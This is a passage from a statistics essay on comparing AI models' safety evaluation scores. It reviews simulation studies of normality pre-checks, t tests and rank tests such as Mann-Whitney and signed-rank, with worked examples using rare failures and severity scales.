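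The check could still be useful if it separated evaluations in which the t test works well from those in which it doesn't. To apply Lemma 1, let Pθ stand for yes-or-no evaluations with plenty of failures and Q for those with very few. Pθ need not be normal, because the lemma's proof uses only the four assumptions. The check rejects practically every sample that contains both outcomes, so the two-stage procedure almost always runs the rank test. α and α* are therefore both close to 1. Their difference is close to zero, so the check adds almost nothing, whatever the values of Δθ and ΔQ.

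The check also uses the wrong part of the data. Shapiro-Wilk begins by sorting the scores, which puts all the zeros before all the ones. For a given number of prompts, its statistic, W, therefore depends only on the number of failures, which the evaluator already has. Spanos and Mayo recommend using the number of failures for the main analysis and checking assumptions with the remaining information, which is the order in which the failures occur.

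Mayo explains that if the outcomes are independent and share one failure probability, every ordering of a given number of failures is equally likely. An evaluator can compare the actual ordering with that standard. Suppose the 500 prompts cover ten topics, with 50 prompts on each, and all seven of model B's failures are on the same topic. If every ordering were equally likely, the probability of this would be about 7 in 10 million. The evaluator would learn that B has a weakness on that topic, and that its overall failure rate depends heavily on how many of the test prompts cover it.

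Mayo recounts that the statistician Jerzy Neyman met a similar problem in data on moth larvae. His first model treated the larvae's positions in a field as independent, and it fitted badly. Moths lay their eggs in batches and the larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva was likely to contain more from the same batch. Neyman therefore developed a new distribution that allowed for clusters.

An evaluator who followed Spanos's advice would start with a Bernoulli model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which each outcome is a failure with probability p, rather than a normal model. Spanos (2018), in *Mis-Specification Testing in Retrospect*, criticises analysts who skip checks and rely on weak assumptions, general claims of robustness and large-sample approximations. That criticism applies less to yes-or-no outcomes, because the Bernoulli model gives the exact distribution of the number of failures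 in a sample of any size.

If a model has no failures, all 500 scores are identical and W is undefined. Statistical software must then either stop with an error or return a conventional value. If that value were W = 1, the routine would treat the scores as normal and select a t test, but a single failure would make it select a rank test instead. A model whose true failure rate is about one in 500 could plausibly have either zero failures or one.

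### The expected number of failures

The observed failure rate is an average, and its distribution should be close to normal but need not be exactly normal. In *Is it impossible to commit Type I errors in statistical significance tests?* (2020), Mayo asks only that the error rates researchers report be close to the actual ones.

The skewness formula given earlier, (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)), measures how lopsided the distribution of the failure rate is. The derivation starts from a single outcome, whose average cubed deviation from the mean is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Dividing this by the variance to the power 1.5 gives the outcome's skewness, and averaging n independent outcomes divides that skewness by √n.

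When failures are rare, the skewness of the failure count is close to 1/√(np), where n is the number of prompts, p is the failure rate and np is the expected number of failures. The skewness is about 1 for one expected failure, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. An evaluation with 500 prompts and a failure rate of 0.2% has almost the same skewness as one with 50,000 prompts and a failure rate of 0.002%, because both have one expected failure.

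A large number of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee on its own that the normal approximation is good. Mayo gives a common rule of thumb that the approximation is good with 40 or 50 observations, as long as the underlying distribution is not too asymmetrical. Rare failures break that condition. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a single outcome has a skewness of about 22, and the average of 50 outcomes still has a skewness of about 3.2.

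A normality check on individual scores does not measure how well a normal distribution approximates the observed failure rate. The Shapiro-Wilk statistic W is about 0.22 both for 5 failures in 100 prompts and for 250 failures in 5,000. If the true rate is 5%, the skewness of the observed rate is 0.41 in the smaller evaluation and only 0.06 in the larger one, where the normal approximation therefore works better. The p-value is also smaller in the larger evaluation, so the test rejects normality more strongly there.

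If two models have the same true failure rate and each answers its own set of n prompts, the skewness of their observed failure rates cancels out in the difference. The difference still isn't close to normal when failures are rare, because it can take only a few values. With one expected failure for each model, about 31% of comparisons would be exact ties.

The expected number of failures depends on the true failure rate, which the evaluator doesn't know, and the observed number can be a poor estimate of it. A model expected to fail three times will fail once or not at all about 20% of the time. Choosing a method based on the observed number would also make the choice depend on the data, which could introduce the same bias as a normality check. Shamsudheen and Hennig cite several statisticians who recommend considering assumptions before collecting the data, using earlier data or a pilot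 study if possible. If earlier versions of a model failed on about one prompt in 500, an evaluator planning another 500-prompt test can expect about one failure and choose in advance a method that doesn't depend on a normal approximation.

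## Simulations of the two-stage procedure

Researchers use simulations to measure how much harm or good the two-stage procedure does. They draw thousands of samples from distributions with known means, apply the procedure to each and count the wrong answers. They have done this since the 1970s and still disagree about whether to check normality first. Much of the disagreement comes from which error rates they reported and which kinds of data they simulated.

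### Error rates after a pass and overall

Rochon and colleagues drew pairs of samples, each with 10 to 50 values, from three distributions: the normal, the uniform (all values between 0 and 1 equally likely) and the exponential (a peak at zero and a long upper tail). Both samples in a pair came from the same distribution, so every significant difference was a Type I error. They checked normality in two ways, by testing each sample separately and by testing the pooled residuals. They also varied the check level, the p-value below which the check rejects normality, from 0.5% to 10%.

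The first simulations looked only at pairs of samples that had passed the normality check. When each sample had 30 values from an exponential distribution and was checked separately, the t test had a Type I error rate of 10.8% at the strictest check level and 17.0% at the loosest. Without a check, the rate was 4.7%. Checking the pooled residuals instead gave rates between 34.7% and 70.9%.

The pooled check also distorted the t test on uniform data, where the Type I error rate reached 37.7% for samples of 50 at the 5% check level. Rochon and colleagues attribute this partly to the pooled check's larger sample, which makes it stricter. The shape of the data probably matters too, because a uniform distribution has sharp edges. When two uniform samples have nearly equal means, subtracting each sample's mean lines up these edges, and the check rejects normality. When the means differ by chance,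 the subtraction staggers the edges, so the pooled data taper more like a bell curve. The check therefore tends to pass the pairs whose means differ most.

The Mann-Whitney test had a similar problem with normal data. Among pairs of normal samples of 10 that failed the normality check at the 5% level, its Type I error rate was 6.9% with separate checks and 8.5% with the pooled check.

Rochon and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on 100,000 pairs per setting. Its overall Type I error rate was between 4.7% and 5.6% throughout. They explain the contrast by splitting the overall rate into two parts:

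P(error) = P(error | pass) × P(pass) + P(error | fail) × P(fail)

Take exponential samples of 30 with separate checks at the 5% level. The error rate is 15.3% for the t test after a pass and 5.0% for the Mann-Whitney test after a failure. But the Shapiro-Wilk test rejects about 97% of such samples, so both samples pass in only about one pair in a thousand:

0.001 × 15.3% + 0.999 × 5.0% ≈ 5.0%

With smaller samples, more pairs pass the normality check, but the distortion is milder. For samples of 10 from an exponential distribution, the t test's error rate among pairs that passed was 7.9%.

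One of the published overall rates doesn't fit the formula. For exponential samples of 10 with separate checks at the 0.5% level, the error rate was 6.0% both after a pass and after a failure, so the overall rate should also be about 6.0%. The published figure is 5.0%, a gap too large to be simulation noise. *Preliminary Tests of Normality When Comparing Three Independent Samples* (Lantz, Andersson and Manfredsson, 2016) reports an error rate of 5.7% in a similar setting with three groups of 15. The procedure's error rate can therefore slightly exceed 5% when samples are small and skewed.

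The high error rates among samples that pass the normality check would matter if an evaluator kept rerunning an evaluation until the scores looked normal. Rochon and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. They conclude that checking is formally incorrect but at worst unnecessary in practice. The t test is robust in large samples, and in small ones the check has little power to detect non-normality.

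Their power results suggest this verdict is slightly too favorable. When one exponential distribution had twice the mean of the other, the t test detected the difference in 72.1% of pairs of samples of 30. The two-stage procedure detected it in 61.0%, almost the same as the Mann-Whitney test (61.2%). The normality check correctly detected that the data weren't normal, but the resulting switch to the Mann-Whitney test reduced power by 11 percentage points.

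### When switching tests helps

Shamsudheen and Hennig added a distribution with heavier tails. They compared groups of 20 and 30 from four distributions, running each setting 100,000 times:

- the normal distribution
- the t distribution with three degrees of freedom (t3), which is symmetric with heavy tails but has a finite variance
- the exponential distribution
- a skew normal distribution, which is moderately lopsided.

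Their two-stage procedure tested the pooled residuals for normality at the 5% level, then ran either Welch's t test or the Mann-Whitney test, depending on the result. They also included a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference in means as large as the observed one.

The table shows the power of each method in percent, with its Type I error rate in brackets.

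| Data | Welch's t test | Mann-Whitney test | Two-stage procedure | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2 (5.0) | 90.8 (4.8) | 92.2 (5.1) | 92.2 (4.9) |
| t3 | 58.7 (4.5) | 74.2 (4.8) | 73.0 (5.2) | 58.6 (4.5) |
| Exponential | 66.1 (4.7) | 51.5 (4.7) | 51.5 (4.8) | 55.3 (4.6) |
| Skew normal | 91.3 (4.9) | 92.2 (4.8) | 92.7 (5.3) | 92.2 (4.8) |

The check rejected normality for most of the t3 and exponential samples, so the procedure used the Mann-Whitney test on them. Compared with always using Welch's t test, this raised power by about 14 percentage points on the t3 data and lowered it by about 15 on the exponential data. Both distributions are clearly not normal, so a normality check treats them alike, although they need different tests.

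On the skew normal data, the two-stage procedure had more power than either of its component tests, but also the highest Type I error rate in the table. Shamsudheen and Hennig cite theory by Albers and colleagues on related two-stage procedures that check whether two variances are equal. Such a procedure can have more power than the standard t test only if it also has a higher Type I error rate.

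These figures also show how little the lemma described earlier promises. It says that checking first beats both tests for some mixture of data sets. On normal data, Welch's t test has a 1.39-point advantage in power over the Mann-Whitney test. On t3 data, the Mann-Whitney test has a 15.42-point advantage. With a perfect check, the gain at the mixture where the two tests are equally good would be

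(0.0139 × 0.1542) / (0.0139 + 0.1542) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 points. That mixture is about 92% normal data sets and 8% t3 data sets. The simulated powers give a gain of 1.2 points there, so the Shapiro-Wilk test achieves nearly all of the possible benefit.

An evaluator who is worried about heavy tails could always use the Mann-Whitney test. Compared with doing that, the two-stage procedure gains 1.4 points on normal data and loses 1.2 points on t3 data. Its benefit looks larger when compared with always using Welch's t test, which does badly on t3 data.

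Shamsudheen and Hennig also consider a researcher who expects half of all data sets to be roughly normal, a quarter t3 and a quarter skew normal. Average power is then 87.5% for the two-stage procedure, 87.0% for the Mann-Whitney test and 83.6% for Welch's t test. They leave out the exponential distribution because it can't produce negative values, but safety scores can't be negative either, so it is a reasonable candidate for them. If it replaces the skew normal distribution in the mixture, average power is 77.2% for the two-stage procedure, 76.8% for the Mann-Whitney test and 77.3% for Welch's t test, so checking no longer gives the highest average power.

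### Why the studies disagree

Lantz and colleagues are among the few researchers who recommend the procedure. They compared three groups of 15, 30 or 60 values, using the Shapiro-Wilk test to choose between ANOVA (which extends the t test to several groups) and the Kruskal-Wallis test. They used normal, uniform and exponential data, plus the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with fatter tails than the normal. With 30 values per group, a medium-sized difference and a check at the 5% level, they found these powers:

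| Data | ANOVA | Kruskal-Wallis test | Two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.2% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Uniform | 53.6% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Laplace | 54.8% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
| Exponential | 56.4% | 84.8% | 84.8% |

With exponential data, the rank test did better than the t test in Lantz and colleagues' study but worse in the other two, because the researchers made the groups differ in different ways. Rochon and colleagues, like Shamsudheen and Hennig, stretched the distribution, so both groups still started at zero but one had a longer tail. Lantz and colleagues kept the spread constant and moved the whole distribution upwards. The lowest values then all came from one group, which rank tests are very good at detecting.

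Safety scores look more like the stretched version. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the minimum is 1 for every model, and a less safe model usually still gets many 1s. The 28-point advantage of the Kruskal-Wallis test over ANOVA may therefore not carry over to safety scores.

The case for the two-stage procedure also depends on what it is compared with. Lantz and colleagues stress that it is much better than ANOVA when data are far from normal. Always using the Kruskal-Wallis test would also achieve this. Across all their settings, the two-stage procedure with a normality check at the 5% level did between 2.4 points worse and 5.0 points better than the Kruskal-Wallis test.

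Much of the early criticism came from researchers who studied only the samples that passed the normality check. Shamsudheen and Hennig describe two such studies. Easterling and Anderson (1978) found that among samples that passed, t statistics followed the expected distribution when the data were normal but not when they were asymmetric. Schucany and Ng (2006) found that checking normality before a one-sample t test moved the Type I error rate among passing samples further from 5%. The rate rose for exponential data and fell for uniform data and for data from the Cauchy distribution, which is very heavy-tailed and has no mean.

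Rochon and Kieser (2011), in *A closer look at the effect of preliminary goodness-of-fit testing for normality*, identified the source of the distortion. Means and standard deviations were distributed differently among samples that passed the check than among all samples. For asymmetric data, the correlation between the mean and standard deviation also changed. These findings are sound, but the decomposition formula shows why they don't establish how the whole procedure performs.

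Rasch, Kubinger and Moder (2011), in *The two-sample t test*, simulated a longer routine that checked each sample for normality with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and switched to the Mann-Whitney test if either failed. If both passed, it checked whether the variances were equal, then used Welch's t test or the standard t test. Their non-normal distributions had an excess kurtosis of 15 and a skewness of up to 3. They reported a separate error rate for each branch. For the most skewed distribution, with equal variances and groups of 10, Welch's t test had an error rate of 21.8% among the samples that reached it.

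But only about 7% of pairs took that branch. Applying Rochon and colleagues' weighting to all three branches gives an overall error rate of about 4.2%, which is closer to 5% than the 3.0% from always using Welch's t test.

In the same calculation, the two-stage procedure failed when the two groups had different spreads. With the most lopsided distribution, two groups of 30, and one standard deviation twice the other, 87% of pairs went to the Mann-Whitney test. Half of those tests gave a significant result, although the means were equal. The procedure's overall Type I error rate was about 45%, compared with 6.5% for using Welch's t test on every pair. With groups of 30 and 100, every pair went to the Mann-Whitney test, and the error rates were 69% for the procedure and 4.6% for Welch's test.

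The Mann-Whitney test detected a difference between the distributions, but not a difference in means. This could easily happen with severity scores if one model gave many mildly harmful answers and another gave a few very harmful ones, with the same mean severity. The overall rates of about 5% in the other studies came from groups with identical distributions, so they don't cover this case.

Rasch and colleagues recommend using Welch's t test without any checks. Their results support this for most of the settings they tried, but the Welch test's error rate reached 12.3% with the most lopsided distribution, unequal spreads and groups of 30 and 10. The normality check in their routine was also weak. With groups of 30, it rejected only about 0.1% of normal pairs, when two checks at the 5% level should have rejected almost 10%.

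Pearce and Derrick, in *Preliminary Testing*, got a less definite result. They also combined normality and variance checks, using groups of 5 to 30 values. Averaged over sample sizes, error rates with the best combination of checks deviated from 5% by 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for the Mann-Whitney test and 0.47 for Welch's t test without checks. They did not study power, and they tested unequal variances only with normal data.

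They also found that the outcome can depend on the software. SPSS and Minitab run different versions of a variance check under the same name. On two groups of 12 exam scores, one version gave p = 0.030, which led to Welch's t test and no significant difference (p = 0.051). The other gave p = 0.071, which led to the standard t test and a significant difference (p = 0.046).

### Looser checks

A normality check that misses too many problems can be made to reject more readily by raising its significance level. Keselman, Othman and Wilcox (2013), in *Preliminary Testing for Normality*, suggest a level of 15% or 20%. They ran three normality tests on 26 non-normal distributions with samples of up to 80 values. The Anderson-Darling test performed best, but with 20 values and a 5% level it detected a distribution with a skewness of 1.3 only 34% of the time. Raising the level to 15% increased this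 to 53%, but also meant rejecting 15% of normal samples.

A higher check level can't reveal extreme values that aren't in the sample. In one of their settings, each value had a 5% chance of coming from a distribution ten times as wide as the one used for the rest. A sample of 20 had a 64% chance of containing at least one such value, and the Anderson-Darling test rejected normality in 67% of samples. The test was mostly detecting whether the sample contained an extreme value. Safety evaluation scores that happened to include no severe failures would similarly tend to pass the check.

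Keselman and colleagues studied only the normality check, not the comparison that follows, so they can't show that a higher significance level for the check leads to better decisions. Lantz and colleagues tested the whole procedure and also favour a higher level. On Laplace data with 30 values per group, raising the level from 0.5% to 10% increased power from 62.4% to 67.6%, but always using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which is a rank test, gave 68.6%. As the level rises, the procedure gets closer to always using the rank test, so this result mainly supports using the rank test every time.

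A looser check reduces power when the t test is the better choice. On Rochon and colleagues' stretched exponential data, with 20 values per group and each group checked separately, the same change in level reduced the procedure's power from 48.2% to 44.6%. The t test alone had a power of 51.8%.

Sample size is another obstacle. *Do not use the Two sample-t-test any more!* (Rasch, Kubinger and Moder, 2009) estimates that a researcher might need about 500 values per group to check normality with reasonable power, but only 23 to compare the means.

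Shamsudheen and Hennig describe a different check, proposed by Zimmerman (2011), in which the analyst runs both the t test and the Mann-Whitney test, keeps the t test if the results are similar and switches to the Mann-Whitney test if they differ greatly. It performed well in Zimmerman's simulations, and it has the advantage of targeting departures from normality that affect the conclusion. But the two tests can also disagree because the t test compares means and the Mann-Whitney test compares order, as in Vitali and Banaji's comparison of GPT-4o's ratings with people's. Zimmerman's rule would probably select the Mann-Whitney test there, even if the analyst had not decided that order mattered more than the mean.

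### Graphs instead of tests

Some statisticians would rather graph the data than test them for normality. The Psychonomic Society's *Why you should check–not just test–your statistical assumptions* presents Itamar Shatz's (2023) point that a p-value doesn't show what kind of departure from normality is present or how large it is. In one illustration, three samples from non-normal distributions all pass the Shapiro-Wilk test, although a graph shows that one is lopsided and another has two peaks.

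Shatz recommends using graphs and measuring how far the data depart from an assumption. In one method, the lineup protocol, people try to pick out a graph of the real data from among graphs of simulated data that meet the assumption. If few succeed, the departure is probably mild.

Graphs are better than a p-value for understanding data, but using a graph to choose a test is still a two-stage procedure. Pearce and Derrick cite a warning by García-Pérez (2012) that this distorts Type I error rates just as a formal check does, because the choice still depends on the data. Shamsudheen and Hennig think visual checks may be fairly safe if analysts act only on striking problems that are known to affect the main test, because analysts would then almost never reject an adequate model.

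Judging normality without a fixed rule relies on the analyst's skill, and a simulation can't test that judgement unless the analyst turns it into a rule. The skill may also be scarce. In a study of 30 PhD students by Hoekstra and colleagues (2012), described by Pearce and Derrick, about 90% said they hadn't checked normality because they were unfamiliar with the assumption.

A graph can be more useful for severity scores than for yes-or-no safety outcomes, where its two bars give no information beyond the failure count. With severity scores, it shows how many outputs received the highest score, which the mean can hide. An evaluator can report that number whichever statistical test the plan specifies.

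### How far the results apply to safety scores

Almost all of these simulations of the full procedure used continuous data, and most used distributions with light or moderate tails. Shamsudheen and Hennig criticise earlier work for this and note that Rochon and colleagues included no distribution with tails heavy enough to challenge the t test. The t3 distribution that Shamsudheen and Hennig used has heavier tails, but it is symmetric, whereas harm usually has a long tail on only one side. Schucany and Ng used the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and found that using the signed-rank test only when the data failed the normality check worked worse than using it every time.

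Run-level scores match the simulated data most closely because they can take many values. If they are roughly normally distributed, the simulations suggest that a normality check will make little difference.

The best evidence for severity scores comes from Keselman and colleagues, who simulated five-point rating scales. One scale had 70% of ratings in the lowest category and 1% in the highest, much like the scores of a fairly safe model. With 20 ratings, the Anderson-Darling test rejected normality every time. It also rejected normality in 87% of samples from a symmetric scale with most ratings near the middle. The mean of 20 such ratings is very close to normal, with an excess kurtosis of about −0.03, so the t test would have been suitable. With 40 ratings, the Anderson-Darling test rejected normality in every sample from all four scales they tried, so the two-stage procedure would always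 have led to a rank test.

In the review by Shamsudheen and Hennig, the study closest to data with many zeros is Campbell (2021), which simulated counts and did not involve a normality check. The procedure started with a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, and switched to one of three more flexible models if tests indicated that the data had too many zeros or too much variation. Campbell recommended this procedure for large samples but found that it could considerably inflate the Type I error rate in small ones. This at least shows that checking a more suitable model first doesn't remove the problem.

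For yes-or-no outcomes from two separate groups, direct calculation can replace simulation. Suppose two models each answer their own set of 500 prompts, and one fails once and the other seven times. The standard t test and the Mann-Whitney test (with the usual correction for ties) both give a p-value of about 0.033. With only two possible scores, the difference in average rank is proportional to the difference in failure rates, so the two tests use almost the same information.

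The same method gives the Type I error rate. If both models have a true failure rate of one in 500, each test gives a false positive in about 1.4% of comparisons, well below the intended 5%. The two tests give the same result for practically every likely pair of failure counts, so the outcome of the normality check makes no difference.

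## Rank tests as the fallback

Rank tests, the two-stage procedure's fallback, compare a different quantity from t tests and have their own assumptions, although textbooks often present them as the safe choice for awkward data. Switching to a rank test makes almost no difference for yes-or-no outcomes, but it can reverse the conclusion for severity scores.

### What the Mann-Whitney test compares

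Imagine drawing one output at random from each of two models, A and B. The Mann-Whitney test concerns the probability that A's output has the higher score, counting a tie as half:

θ = P(A > B) + ½P(A = B)

If neither model's outputs tend to score higher, θ is 0.5. The test estimates θ by comparing every output from A with every output from B, which is equivalent to adding up ranks.

The Mann-Whitney test is not a test of medians or means, although researchers often describe it as a test of medians. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives real and constructed counterexamples to that description. In *Some Observations on the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test*, Emerson (2011) constructs two groups in which θ is 0.58 in favour of the first, although the second has the higher mean (1.70 against 1.61) and the higher median (2.17 against 1.01).

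Emerson also shows that θ can rank three groups in a circle. Suppose that, on a severity scale from 1 to 5, model X scores 1 on 40% of prompts and 4 on the rest, model Y always scores 3, and model Z scores 2 on 60% of prompts and 5 on the rest. In random pairs of outputs, X's is more severe than Y's 60% of the time, Y's is more severe than Z's 60% of the time, and Z's is more severe than X's 64% of the time. With enough outputs, Mann-Whitney tests would show each model to be worse than one of the others, so none would come out as the safest. The mean scores (2.8, 3.0 and 3.2) put the models in order, if the numbers on the scale are meaningful enough to average.

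The p-value is a separate problem because the standard calculation assumes that the two groups have identical distributions if the null hypothesis is true. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated skewed distributions with equal means and medians but slightly different spreads. For one pair, the Mann-Whitney test gave a significant result in 9.5% of comparisons with 10 values per group and in 74.7% with 1,000, while the rate for Welch's t test stayed between 4% and 5%. The difference in spread caused the extra significant Mann-Whitney results, as in the simulations by Rasch and colleagues.

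Even when θ is exactly 0.5, the Mann-Whitney test's Type I error rate can differ from the nominal level. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, simulated normal groups with equal means but unequal variances and sizes. The error rate stayed near 9% however large the samples were. Evaluators usually give both models the same number of prompts, which helps. With equal group sizes and Karch's unequal variances, the large-sample formula gives a rate of about 6%.

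Karch recommends the Brunner-Munzel test, which also compares θ with 0.5 but doesn't assume identical distributions. In Karch's simulations, it controlled the error rate well and had about as much power as the Mann-Whitney test.

Severity scores usually have a short, bounded scale. Fagerland, Sandvik and Mowinckel (2011) simulated four such scales, from 0–2 to 0–5, in *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables*. When the two distributions had equal means, the error rate fell outside 4–6% in 34% of settings for the Mann-Whitney test, 6.8% for Welch's t test and 1.8% for the Brunner-Munzel test. The Mann-Whitney test's largest errors came with unequal group sizes. But the simulated distributions had fewer low scores than a typical safety evaluation. Even the most lopsided one on the 0–4 scale had a mean of 0.75.

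### What the signed-rank test compares

If paired differences are symmetric around zero, the positive and negative differences should have about equal rank sums in the signed-rank test. The null hypothesis is therefore that the differences are symmetric and that their mean is zero. A significant result can mean that either condition is false.

If the differences aren't symmetric, the test is about their pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two randomly drawn differences. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the pseudomedian is about 0.84 and the median is about 0.69.

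Suppose two models answer the same prompts and a judge scores the answers from 1 to 5. Model B scores one point higher than A on 20% of prompts, four points lower on 5%, and the same on the rest. The mean difference is zero, so a paired t test gives p = 1. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.17 with 100 prompts and p = 0.003 with 500 prompts in the same proportions, favoring B. It ranks the four-point losses above the one-point gains, but not four times as high, so the losses no longer cancel the gains.

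More data makes this problem worse, because the gap between the positive and negative ranks stays the same as a share of the total while random variation around it shrinks. Urbano argues that this makes the signed-rank test unsuitable for comparing search engines, where researchers usually run two systems on the same queries and compare mean scores. Of the 25 textbooks Urbano reviewed, only about half mention the symmetry assumption, and 18 describe non-parametric methods, which include rank tests, as making no assumptions.

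Urbano measured how asymmetric real differences are, using 1,209 sets of results submitted to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Pairing systems from the same evaluation gave 53,703 pairs. Over 50 queries, the absolute skewness of the differences was above 0.5 for roughly half of the pairs and above 1.5 for roughly a tenth.

Urbano then simulated differences with a true mean of zero, drawing 100,000 samples per setting. For one asymmetric distribution, the signed-rank test's Type I error rate was 11.7% with 50 differences, 62.9% with 500 and 100% with 5,000. The t test's error rates at the same sample sizes were 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0%.

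A further set of simulations varied the skewness. The table shows Type I error rates in percent for three of the levels.

| Skewness of the differences | Test | 50 differences | 500 differences | 5,000 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (typical of TREC) | t test | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| | Signed-rank | 6.1 | 15.6 | 84.1 |
| 1.5 (top tenth) | t test | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| | Signed-rank | 14.1 | 75.7 | 100 |
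| 5 (top thousandth) | t test | 9.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| | Signed-rank | 49.3 | 100 | 100 |

The t test also has problems with very asymmetric data. At a skewness of 5, its error rate was 18.9% with five differences and 9.8% with 50. The test improves with more data because averaging reduces the skewness, and Urbano's figures fit this closely. The mean has a skewness of about 0.2 both with 50 differences at a skewness of 1.5 and with 500 at a skewness of 5, and the error rate was 5.8% in both cases.

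Safety scores can be more asymmetric than anything in Urbano's simulations. If one model never fails and the other fails on about one prompt in 500, the differences have a skewness of about 22, and their mean over 500 prompts has a skewness of about 1. In Urbano's most asymmetric setting with 50 differences, the mean had a skewness of 0.7. Urbano's results are good evidence against using the signed-rank test to compare means, but they don't show that the t test is reliable when failures are this rare.

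When the differences were symmetric, both tests worked well with at least 50 differences, even with heavy tails. With only five, the signed-rank test almost never rejected the null hypothesis. The smallest two-sided p-value it can give for five untied differences is 1/16, or 0.0625, so an evaluator who compares five paired runs this way can't get a significant result at the 5% level.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

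Most of these problems disappear when each score is 0 or 1. Let the models' failure rates be p_A and p_B. A's output has the higher score when A fails and B does not, which has probability p_A(1 − p_B). The scores tie when both fail or neither does. Adding half the probability of a tie gives

θ = ½ + (p_A − p_B)/2

so θ contains the same information as the difference in failure rates. Emerson points out that independent yes-or-no outcomes with equal failure rates have identical distributions. The Mann-Whitney test therefore can't mistake a difference in spread for a difference in failure rates.

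If we treat the two sets of scores in the running example as independent, Welch's t test, the standard t test and the Mann-Whitney test all give a p-value of about 0.033.

The Mann-Whitney figure depends on a correction for ties, because 992 of the 1,000 scores are zero. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.74. This is a practical risk because statistics packages can handle ties differently. *Assumptions and testing* (2015), a blog post, discusses a 1999 paper that compared 11 packages and found that they did not always give the same Mann-Whitney result, mainly for this reason. In the paper's example, 19 of the 24 values were identical, and the post argues that a rank test isn't very attractive for such data.

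For paired yes-or-no scores, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. Statistical software usually drops the zeros before running the signed-rank test. The remaining differences all have the same absolute size, so they share the same average rank, and the sum of the positive ranks is the number of positive differences times a constant. The test is then equivalent to a sign test, which checks whether positive and negative differences are equally common.

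Urbano's objection does not apply here. Differences between yes-or-no scores can only be −1, 0 or 1, so if their mean is zero, −1 and 1 must be equally likely, which makes the distribution symmetric.

The paired tests also agree closely in the running example. If the models differ on six prompts, both the paired t test and the signed-rank test give a p-value of about 0.014. If they differ on eight, both tests give about 0.034. The signed-rank p-values use the normal approximation without a continuity correction. An exact test is safer with so few differing prompts.

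The equivalence no longer holds when an evaluator collects several answers per prompt and scores each prompt by the share that fail. The differences then vary in size and may be asymmetric, even though each answer is still graded pass or fail.

### The case for rank tests

Rank tests are useful when a few extreme values inflate a t test's standard error enough to hide a consistent difference between the groups' other values. This is why the Mann-Whitney test had much more power than Welch's t test on the t3 data that Shamsudheen and Hennig simulated.

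The loss of power from using a rank test can also be small. If the distributions of two large groups differ only by a shift, the Mann-Whitney test needs at most about 16% more data than the t test to reach the same power. With heavy tails, it usually needs less data than the t test. Emerson objects that these efficiency results almost always assume such a shift. Safety scores seldom differ that way, since most outputs from both models usually get the lowest score.

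In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, Fay and Proschan (2010) observe that researchers often start with a vague question, such as which of two groups generally has larger responses, and that either test could then be acceptable. They therefore list many pairs of null and alternative hypotheses, which they call perspectives, and work out how each test performs under each pair.

Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), summarise the results. When θ differs from 0.5, the Mann-Whitney test's power approaches 100% as the samples grow, but the t test's may not. When the means differ and the variances are finite, the t test's power approaches 100%, but the Mann-Whitney test's may not. Both results take identical distributions as the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is only that the means are equal, and the distributions can have any shape, no valid test can have power above its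 significance level.

*DiagSet* (2021), a paper on classifying images of prostate tissue, describes Fay and Proschan's advice. The Mann-Whitney test can have more power when distributions are extremely heavy-tailed or skewed, but they recommend the t test when tails are less heavy. According to *DiagSet* and Healy, Fay and Proschan advise against basing the choice on whether the data look normal. Their argument for rank tests therefore doesn't support the two-stage procedure.

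Another argument for rank tests is that severity scores may be only ordered labels. Karch gives the example of a depression therapy with four possible outcomes, from no improvement to symptom-free, and 10,000 patients in each group. When the outcomes are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, the treatment and control groups have the same mean, and Welch's t test gives p > 0.999. Coding the lowest outcome as 0 instead of 1 changes the t test's result to p = 0.005. The Mann-Whitney test gives p > 0.999 under both codings, because the order of the outcomes hasn't changed.

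*A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* goes further and argues that means do not meaningfully define an effect for ordinal data such as agreement ratings. Fagerland and colleagues, by contrast, prefer means for short bounded scales if the mean makes sense for the subject matter. They had in mind counts, such as clinic visits, where two is twice as many as one. A judge model's severity scores could be closer to either case, depending on how the evaluators defined the levels.

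Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019) provide the strongest evidence for the signed-rank test in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They fitted statistical models to real search systems and used them to generate new results. To simulate no difference, they ran the same modelled system twice. To simulate an improvement, they raised the scores of relevant documents in small steps. The signed-rank and sign tests detected improvements more often than the t test, and the signed-rank test's Type I error rate was close to 5%.

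*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) found, in a simulation with more than 500 million p-values, that the signed-rank test had high power but made too many Type I errors, especially in large samples. The t test's Type I error rate stayed close to the intended level.

Urbano suggests that the null hypotheses may explain the disagreement. Two runs of the same system have identical score distributions, so their score differences are symmetric, as the signed-rank test assumes. Two different systems can have the same mean score but do well on different queries, which can make their score differences asymmetric.

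For safety evaluations, the right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. Parapar and colleagues' setting fits when checking that a software update has left a model's behaviour unchanged. Urbano's setting fits better when comparing the mean severity of two separately trained models, because they will almost never behave identically.

### When ranks and means disagree

Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, graded for severity from 0 to 10. Model A has 20 outputs of severity 1, and model B has 10 of severity 10. All their other outputs score 0.

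A's mean severity is 20/1,000, or 0.02, and B's is 100/1,000, or 0.10, five times as high. But when one output is drawn at random from each model, A's is more severe 1.98% of the time and B's 1% of the time. Counting ties as half, θ is 0.505, so A ranks as the worse model.

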